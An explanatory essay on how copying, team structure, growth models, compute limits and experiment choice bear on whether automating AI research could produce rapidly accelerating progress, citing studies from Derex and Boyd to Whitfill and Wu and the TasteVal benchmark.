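In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd designed an experiment to show how copying can hold a group back. Groups of six people tried to make a virtual medicine by combining three ingredients at a time. They began with six ingredients, which allowed 56 combinations, and each person had 72 attempts.

Two of the combinations unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Someone who had A1 could discover A2 and then A3, while B1 led to B2 and B3. Each step produced a more effective medicine. A group needed both A3 and B3 to go beyond the third step.

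After every attempt, everyone in some groups could see what the other five members had made. Other groups were split into three pairs, and each person saw only their partner's work, except that from halfway through, somebody occasionally visited another pair.

None of the fully connected groups found both A3 and B3. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups did, and all seven combined them to make something better. Copying trapped the fully connected groups in the following way:

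1. One person happened to find A1, which made a better medicine than any of the original ingredients.
2. The others saw the higher score and copied it. In almost 70% of cases, participants adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts.
3. The group improved the medicine with A2 and A3.
4. Anyone who went back to look for B1 would now make a worse medicine than before, so hardly anyone did.
5. The group ran out of improvements on the A path, and could not continue because nobody had B3.

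Each person in this sequence did better by copying the leader than by starting again, but the group lost the chance to combine two lines of work. Fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they made their best medicine after only 35 attempts and then stopped improving.

Separate pairs were more likely to explore both paths, because a group that follows one leader explores only one. All three pairs picked the same path in three of the twelve groups, the same share expected if each pair picks at random (2 × (1/2)³, or 25%).

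David Lazer and Allan Friedman had found the same pattern in a simulation, *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They gave 100 problem-solvers a puzzle of many yes-or-no choices, in which the value of each choice depended on several others. In each round, a solver copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better. Otherwise it changed one of its own choices and kept the change if it helped.

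When every solver could see every other, they all quickly adopted the best early solution and got stuck there, because no single change could improve it. When the solvers stood in a line and saw only their neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, so different parts of the line kept working on different ideas and the population eventually reached a better answer. The line had no advantage on simple puzzles, where every improvement led towards the same best solution.

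Both studies depend on rules that make early mistakes hard to escape. Derex and Boyd built a task that required two separate discoveries, and Lazer and Friedman's solvers could change only one choice at a time. People can sometimes make larger jumps. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched for the best solution to a complex problem. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better than the others, even though the problem was meant to favour slower networks.

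Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. In Mason and Watts's experiments, participants searched a map and could try any point at any time, so a group stuck in one area could leave it in a single move. Derex and Boyd's participants had to make one discovery before the next became possible. Research includes both kinds of task. A programmer can change a setting and test it at once, but a new computer design may need years of work before it outperforms the old one.

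Isolation also has drawbacks. Participants in the medicine experiment could easily learn a discovery from someone else, but real groups that rarely meet may lose skills or fail to understand one another's work. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, modeled this tradeoff and found that knowledge accumulated fastest when the population was neither fully connected nor highly divided. The best amount of contact depends on the task, so their model does not give a general rule for how many groups to create.

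Research groups may also be able to share some things and not others. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) compared 16-person networks working on a complex problem. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts also knew one another, people gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. This suggests that sharing facts and sharing ideas can have different effects. A research group could therefore share its measurements widely but let separate teams interpret them before they compare conclusions, though the study did not test that arrangement.

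### What changed when teams replaced lone inventors

Industrial laboratories brought inventors together under one employer. *Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024) linked American patents from 1856 to 1945 to census records and surveys of company laboratories. The share of patents by teams was flat or fell slightly until the early 1920s, then began to rise abruptly. Almost all of the increase came from firms, especially those with laboratories. By the 1940s, firms with laboratories produced over 40% of team patents.

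Most of these teams had only two inventors. In the nineteenth century, a machinist had often worked with a less skilled factory worker, but company teams more often combined related expertise, such as a chemist with a chemical engineer. Members of company teams were also nearly twice as likely to invent together again within ten years. Laboratory teams were better able to work over long distances.

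Hartog and colleagues counted a patent as novel if it combined types of technology that no earlier patent had combined. About 5.4% of patents met this test. The rate was 3.3 percentage points higher for laboratory teams than for lone inventors who were not engineers and worked outside firms. Teams outside firms had no advantage over those lone inventors. Working together was therefore not enough on its own, and something about firms and laboratories seems to have mattered.

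It is hard to say what made inventors in laboratories more inventive. Laboratories gave them equipment, steady funding, specialist colleagues and a place to share ideas, but may also have hired people who were already more inventive. When Hartog and colleagues allowed for differences between fields of technology over time, the advantage of teams fell by about a third. They describe their results as correlations, and a new combination of technologies is not necessarily useful.

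The laboratories' teams produced more novel combinations, even though their members had more similar jobs and ages than before and included far fewer women than there were among independent inventors. This suggests that a group can search widely without being very diverse, provided that someone organises and pays for the search. The finding is consistent with Derex and Boyd, whose groups benefited from exploring different paths rather than from having different kinds of members.

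After 1945, company teams' lead in novel combinations shrank, and by the last quarter of the century they did worse than teams outside firms. Hartog and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that larger teams became too hard to coordinate, since the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The decline of the industrial laboratories may have been at least as important.

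## What growth models say about a surge of AI researchers

Economists have a standard equation that relates technological progress to the number of people working on it. The equation accounts for the difficulty of coordinating large teams and for ideas getting harder to find. If AI systems do the research, it implies a condition under which progress would keep speeding up.

### The law of idea production

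The equation is:

Growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. In AI, A usually means the efficiency of the methods, so it doubles when a company can get the same result from half the compute. L is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is.

λ (lambda) measures the returns to adding researchers who work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve technology twice as fast. If it is lower, they gain less, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they never do. The higher β is, the more extra researchers a field needs just to keep up its pace.

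Paul Romer's 1990 growth model amounts to setting λ to 1 and β to 0, so that growth is proportional to the amount of research. Kremer's account of world population makes the same assumption. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes Charles Jones's 1995 objection that research had expanded greatly over the previous century, yet economic growth had not sped up. Jones's version of the law therefore allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers making one another less productive.

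Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues examined individual fields in 2020. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the results, maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took substantially more researchers over time.

If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers improve technology about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5), and a thousand times as many improve it about 32 times as fast. This speedup fades as the easier ideas run out. If β is 0.25 and the number of researchers stays at its new level, a tenfold increase keeps growth above its old rate until the technology is 100 times better (10^(0.5/0.25)). A single surge of researchers therefore raises the growth rate only temporarily, though possibly for a long time.

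### When better AI means more researchers

Better methods do not create more human researchers, but they do allow a company to run more AI agents on the same chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as L = C × A, where C is the compute available for research. Putting that into the law gives:

Growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If C is fixed, each doubling of A doubles the amount of AI labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The doubling also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Researchers often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

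Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with imaginary agents that each write one research paper a month. There is one agent at first, and its first two papers double efficiency, which allows a second agent to run.

| Efficiency doubling | Agents at work | Papers needed, if they triple each time | Months taken | Papers needed, if they rise by half each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
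| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, it takes 50% longer and progress fizzles out. If each requires only 50% more papers, it takes 25% less time than the last, and the agents would complete an infinite number of doublings within eight months. That is impossible, so physical limits would have to slow them down before then.

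Progress can be fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes the software about 30 times better in under a year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Those figures assume that λ is 1. While r determines whether growth accelerates, λ also affects how quickly it does. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 3, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, instead of 63%. With the same first month, the infinite series of doublings takes about 145 days instead of 81. The first month would probably be slower too, because the initial surge of agents would achieve less.

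These models account only for how many agents a company can run, not how intelligent each one is. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since agents could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

If technology and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought applies this to computer algorithms in general. For large problems, the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. But few programmers do research on algorithms, and Forethought puts little trust in this estimate.

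Epoch AI has made more careful estimates for particular fields, which Forethought collects.

*Central estimates of r*

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

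Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these, where the plausible range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. It then raises its best guess to between 1 and 4, because the efficiency figures leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after training, each of which might double r. But companies kept adding hardware during the period the data cover, and the question is what agents could do with a fixed amount, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to determine the answer.

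Later estimates have not settled whether r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, obtained central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else ran short, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill also found that treating compute as a separate input reduces the effective value of r to about a third, which puts it below 1.

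The data have other weaknesses. Researchers in one field use ideas from others, and companies use ideas from universities, so any count of the people responsible for an improvement is rough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data. Much of the rest may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger, which agents with fixed hardware could not benefit from in the same way. Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which would make an explosion more likely.

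*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses judgements like these to estimate odds. It gives a 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation, assumes an initial speedup of between 2-fold and 32-fold, and allows efficiency to improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion before reaching its limits. It estimates about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year and about a 20% chance of at least ten, but these odds are no more reliable than the guesses used to produce them.

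METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a note on a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists. According to the note, the most uncertain relationship in the paper's model is the effect of more capable AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and the parameter estimates are very loose. The researchers list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

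Even a precise estimate of r would not be enough to predict how much a sudden surge of agents would help. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.7 in one field, and λ is 0.3 and β is 0.21 in another. Both have an r of about 1.4, so if the number of researchers had grown steadily at the same rate in both, their technologies would have improved at the same rate. But a thousandfold surge in researchers would at first make progress 1,000 times as fast in the first field and only about eight times as fast in the second.

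### Partial automation

The models discussed so far assume that AI does all the research. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy uses a 2019 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to explain what happens if AI does only part of it. In this model, invention consists of many tasks, all of them necessary.

In Clancy's example, each step forward in technology takes twice as much work as the one before. Machines take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year, and the people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones. Since the population also grows by 0.7% a year, the number of people per remaining task rises by 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. Society therefore takes one step every 23 years, compared with one every century without automation.

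That pace is much faster, but it doesn't accelerate. After a century, machines do 90% of the tasks, yet progress still comes at one step every 23 years because people have to do the rest. Until machines can do every task, the pace depends on how quickly automation advances, not on how much is already automated.

This result depends on every task being essential. If agents could replace some experiments with more careful analysis of old results, the tasks left to people would slow the agents less. Automation inside AI companies is also advancing far faster than 2.3% a year, so even this model allows a large temporary speedup.

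### Feedback from other industries

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the law of idea production to a network of research fields. They identify two kinds of feedback:

- Technological feedback occurs when progress in one field makes research in another more productive. Better AI software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more software research.
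- Economic feedback occurs when new technology raises output and some of the extra income pays for more research.

Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Software research can therefore start explosive growth that it could not sustain alone.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, so software progress slows toward zero on fixed hardware. If each 1% improvement in software also brings in enough money to buy 0.3% more compute for research, research effort rises by about 1.3% instead of 1%. This raises the growth rate by 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65%, more than the 0.6% lost as new ideas get harder to find, so growth accelerates. Cleveland's furnaces had a weaker version of this loop.

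Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they fully automated software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, simulated growth became infinite within six years. In their World Commerce Review column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they put the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13% of tasks.

That surprisingly low threshold comes partly from the formula they use to combine human and AI work. In this formula, doubling the work done by AI always raises output by the same percentage, however little people do. This rules out the bottleneck in Clancy's example. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, and show that AI can still overcome them if it takes over new tasks fast enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate, so the six-year figure is more useful as an illustration of how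 strong the feedback could be than as a forecast.

### The time each generation takes

These models also assume that improvement is continuous. In practice, a company has to develop and train a new AI model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time", and shows that growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

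Suppose each generation of AI takes three months, and the first four improve it by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, AI is 1,024 times better and the improvements are still getting larger, but the total improvement remains finite at every date. Three months is realistic, since Chan and colleagues note that training the largest models can take that long or longer.

Companies could shorten the loop by using part of any gain in training efficiency to train models faster. Forethought suggests that if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Companies can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Nobody knows how much time either method could save.

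Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. For example, if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, then A grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that give a date for a singularity. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of very fast progress, because a thousandfold improvement in a year would matter just as much without a singularity.

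### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Most of these models also assume that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast, and a company could reach any speed by adding enough of them. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

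Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls "parallelization technology". It covers everything that helps researchers divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once without stopping the production line. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents would also count.

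Effective research is then limited to the smaller of two quantities:

- the raw research effort available
- the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use

If a company has a million agents but can usefully divide its work among only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing. With a low λ, by contrast, each extra researcher adds less but still adds something. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. With automated research, the number of researchers could grow so fast that progress is limited instead by how many of them can usefully share the work.

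### Three possible outcomes

Better technology can also raise the limit, so the outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises as technology improves. Suppose each doubling of AI technology gives the company four times as much research effort but also doubles the effective research needed to maintain the same growth rate.

| Case | Amount of research the company can use in parallel, after each doubling of technology | Effect on growth |
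|---|---|---|
| 1. The limit rises at least as fast as research effort | 4 times as much, or more | The growth rate doubles each time, as in the standard models |
| 2. The limit rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology | 3 times as much | The growth rate rises by half each time, so there is still an explosion, but a slower one |
| 3. The limit rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Twice as much | The growth rate may be higher than before automation, but it stops rising |

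The historical estimates of r cannot distinguish between these cases. If r is below 1, Trammell's model has no explosion with fixed inputs either. If r is above 1, whether an explosion occurs also depends on how fast the limit rises, which researchers have barely studied. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence incomplete, especially on timing.

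### Why AI research is hard to divide

No company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

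Many experiments also have what Trammell calls "serial depth", meaning that some steps cannot begin until others have finished. If a project needs ten week-long experiments and each depends on the last, it takes ten weeks no matter how many agents work on it. More compute lets a company run more projects side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

The thinking also needs coordination, because a million agents have to make different plans, learn from one another's results and spread out across the promising directions. Trammell thinks the switch from human to machine researchers could greatly increase the number who can usefully work together, because copies can share their training and notes so easily. But that increase would happen only once, like the gain from sharing furnace results in Cleveland. After that, the company would have to keep finding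 better ways to divide the work.

Automation could also speed up research in ways other than adding agents. Agents could develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and they would not leave to start rival companies. They may also think faster. Forethought imagines an AI system that does a month's thinking in a day. A hundred agents that think ten times as fast would avoid much of the duplication among a thousand slower ones, although they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Trammell's limit is therefore a better argument against relying on adding agents alone than against a speedup from automation in general.

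### How to measure the limit

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time. One suitable problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Because every group starts from the same point, the test would help separate the difficulties of working in parallel from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over time.

Suppose groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents each work for a day. If every tenfold increase in agents produced about 3.2 times as much progress, λ would be about 0.5. If 1,000 agents made no more progress than 100 agents, the group would have reached its limit. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether the limit had changed.

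Trammell's full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT training. If most of them work independently, many teams could have found them at the same time. If later ones work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

Both tests would be cheap by the standards of AI companies, but results from NanoGPT may be too optimistic. An agent can test a change to a small model quickly, while changes to the largest models may need long training runs, so more of frontier research probably has to be done in sequence.

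### What history can say about λ

Nobody can calculate λ for Cornwall or Cleveland. *Lean's Engine Reporter* recorded the engines' performance, but not how many people were trying to improve them or how much time they spent on it. The number of new engines, their designs and the amount of sharing also changed together, so simply comparing the number of engineers with the rate of progress would mix up these effects.

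The cases suggest that λ depends on how people organise their work. Shared engine results helped engineers avoid repeating one another's tests, so the Reporter was a kind of parallelization technology. More sharing does not always help, though. In Derex and Boyd's medicine experiment, the groups that saw everything all followed the same early success, and extra members would probably have followed it too. In Cleveland, some work also had to happen in sequence, because builders had to see how one furnace height performed before risking the next.

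Using modern patents, Moretti found that inventors each produce slightly more in larger clusters. That would imply a λ slightly above 1 if one city were the whole field. But inventors in different cities compete for the same discoveries, and comparing cities does not capture the loss to an inventor in Seattle when one in Boston makes a discovery first. The λ for the whole field is therefore probably lower.

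The number of researchers also grew slowly in the past. Chan and colleagues note that the American research workforce took seven decades to grow 100-fold, and that an automated one could do so in months or years. During those decades, people had time to develop journals, specialist firms and company laboratories that helped larger numbers work together. Even a reliable historical λ would include the benefit of those changes, so it could overstate what a sudden surge of researchers would achieve. But AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, and the historical cases cannot show which difference matters more.

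## How compute and experiments limit AI research

In the simplest growth models, researchers are the only input to research. In practice, AI researchers also need computer chips to test their ideas, and a company that makes a thousand copies of an agent has no more chips than before. How much the copies achieve depends on how much experimentation they can replace with better thinking.

### What an experiment uses

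To test a change to a training method, a researcher trains one model with the change and another without it, then compares their scores. Training is partly random, so a careful researcher repeats the runs to check that the difference isn't luck. With three runs of each version, testing one idea takes six training runs.

Chip time is the main cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate it with this formula:

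Cost = (total operations ÷ operations one chip completes in an hour) × price of a chip per hour

The chips in this estimate can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, but training usually achieves only 15% to 35% of that. At 25% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Six such runs cost about $13.5 million, while six runs with a thousandth as many operations cost about $13,500. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to try ideas on small models first.

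Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug them, and chips sit idle between runs. When each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, extra agents can't shorten the sequence.

### Where the companies' compute goes

Companies use compute for research and development (R&D), which includes training new models, and for serving users. Epoch AI has figures for three companies.

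*Spending on compute in 2025*

| Company | Period | R&D | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full year | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts when they went public. Anthropic's figures are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections.

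AI companies use most of their R&D compute for work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3% and 22.6% for a year ending in 2025. The rest of the spending went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released.

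If Anthropic divided its R&D compute as OpenAI did, about $40 of every $100 it spent on compute in 2025 went to serving users, $6 to training released models and $54 to other research. Its spending has grown quickly since then. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

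In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found no published data on how much research compute runs agents and how much runs their experiments. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

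### How far researchers can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If they hardly change that ratio, σ is close to zero, which suggests that each researcher needs a certain amount of compute to be useful. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

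If researchers and compute have equal weight, the standard formula is:

Research output = [½ × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

C is compute and L is the number of researchers, and both start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes C^½ × L^½.

If σ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1. A thousand times as many researchers with the same compute would then produce 1 ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/1,000), or just under twice, as much research.

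*Research output with compute held fixed, as a multiple of its starting level*

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times as many | 2.0 | 1,000 | About 250,000 |

At σ = 0.5, adding researchers can at most double output, though doubling compute as well would double it again. Values just below 1 are much less restrictive. At σ = 0.9, a thousand times as many researchers would produce about 17 times as much output, and adding still more could raise output to at most 512 times its original level. Complementarity therefore prevents endless growth on fixed compute but may still allow a large speedup.

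These figures are for research effort, and progress may speed up by less. If λ, the measure of returns to parallel research, is 0.5, a 266-fold increase in effort makes progress about 16 times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI methods improve ever faster on fixed hardware:

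- If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and λ must be larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, because λ counts only in proportion to the researchers' weight. With equal weights, half of λ must be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

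### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with its wages and the price of renting chips. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured compute as a raw quantity, σ was 2.58, so researchers and compute were substitutes. When they measured it as the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

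For example, suppose that over several years wages stay the same, the price of compute falls by 90%, and the largest model needs 100 times as much compute as before. A company keeps the same staff and buys 100 times as much research compute.

| | Raw compute | Experiments the size of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Price | One-tenth | 10 times as high |
| Amount per researcher | 100 times as much | Unchanged |
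| What the company did | Bought far more as the price fell | Bought no fewer as the price rose |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0 |

The company makes the same purchases in both columns. Raw compute became cheap and the company used it heavily, so compute looks like a good substitute for staff. Large experiments became expensive, yet the company didn't replace them with more staff, so the experiments look essential.

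The data cannot show which measure is right. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. The fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant. But a constant fraction means that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their estimate for such experiments could be badly wrong if that number did change.

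This result is therefore weak evidence that compute will stop an intelligence explosion. It is more useful for showing that whether compute would stop one depends on how large researchers' experiments need to be.

### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

If results from small models reliably predict results from large ones, a company can keep its experiments small while its products grow. Otherwise, useful experiments become more expensive each time the largest models get bigger. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say more data is needed.

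One reason to expect experiments to get larger is that some improvements mainly help large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that training methods improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. A researcher who tested only small models would have underestimated or missed some of the best ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with this formula:

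Capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of the methods and T is the compute for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the better methods need more compute than the company has. Automated researchers could find those methods, but the company would still need more chips to use them.

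But companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger models every year. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the sizes they could already train. Past progress therefore probably makes future progress look more dependent on scale than it has to be, though nobody knows by how much.

### Chips compared with blast furnaces

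Copies of an AI researcher can suggest better designs, but they don't add compute for testing them, just as extra engineers would not have added furnaces in Allen's account of Cleveland.

Companies that follow the leaders are in a similar position. MiniMax and Z.ai can learn from the leaders' publications and the behaviour of the leaders' models, which should let them skip many experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's is similar. Excluding one family of video models, whose training compute is hard to estimate, lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. Epoch AI concludes that companies still have to pay for experiments despite what they learn from others. Even a company that knew exactly how to copy a rival's method would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

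Unlike Cleveland's experimental furnaces, which also made iron, most AI experiments produce nothing to sell, so the company has to pay their full cost. A final training run is more like a furnace, since it creates a product and also shows whether the design works.

A chip can also start a new experiment as soon as the last one ends. A furnace tested one height and then made iron for years, so if ironmasters stopped building, their trials nearly stopped too. An AI company that stopped buying chips could keep running experiments, though its existing hardware would limit the rate.

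Unlike Cleveland's engineers, however, AI agents doing research compete with their own experiments for chips. If σ is 1 and the two uses have equal weight, research output is highest when the company splits its chips evenly between agents and experiments. Raising the agents' share from 10% to 50% would increase output by two-thirds, but raising it again to 90% would cancel that gain.

Companies are still adding chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. But they also report that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. If the compute needed for a useful experiment grew that fast too, companies could not run more of these experiments, even with the added chips.

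### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Researchers already use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. They train several models of increasing size, plot how performance changes and extend the curve. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this. If a run with a thousandth of the compute gives a reliable result, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. By contrast, an ironmaster could hardly have learned from a tabletop furnace whether coke would crumble under a 70-foot column of ore.

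A fixed thousandfold saving makes research much faster, but in the paper's model it is a one-time gain that doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict the results of large ones.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700. A company could therefore run about 700 times as many experiments at that level of performance on the same chips.

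Researchers no longer learn much from a model as weak as GPT-2, though. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm applies equally to experiments and to the largest training runs. If a company has enough research compute for three runs as large as its biggest, doubling the efficiency of every run gives it better models, but it can still do only three runs at that scale. Greater efficiency increases the number of useful experiments only if researchers can still answer their questions with models below the new frontier.

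Agents may also improve the easiest parts of training first and then make slower progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with changes that take little compute to test, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new model designs. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute. If agents cut the compute for one by a factor of 100 and leave the other unchanged, the total falls by slightly less than half.

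### Better choice of experiments

A good researcher gets more from a fixed amount of compute by choosing informative experiments and abandoning poor ideas early. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this as well as human experts.

They created eight AI research problems and kept them private so that models could not have seen the answers. They also published a similar problem that they left out of the test. In it, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small model. The amount of text ranges from 1.47 billion tokens in Chinese to 12 million in Zulu, but every language counts equally in the score. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share and repeats the Zulu text until it fills its share. Later experiments might filter out spam or change the order of the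 documents.

The test separates choosing experiments from programming them:

1. The AI model or human expert describes an experiment.
2. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and trains the model on a single chip.
3. The agent reports the results.
4. The model or expert decides what to try next, until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

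Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard. They could not use AI to choose experiments or interpret the results.

The main measure is the "compute multiplier". If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight problems and results varied greatly between them.

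The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the quality of their final solutions, regardless of how quickly the models found them, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved faster at saving compute than at finding better solutions.

Choosing better experiments helps most when compute is scarce. If σ is 0.5, a thousand copies of an average researcher double output. If they also get 2.3 times as much from each hour of compute, output rises to about 4.6 times its original level. That extra gain requires better researchers, because more copies with the same judgement would add almost nothing.

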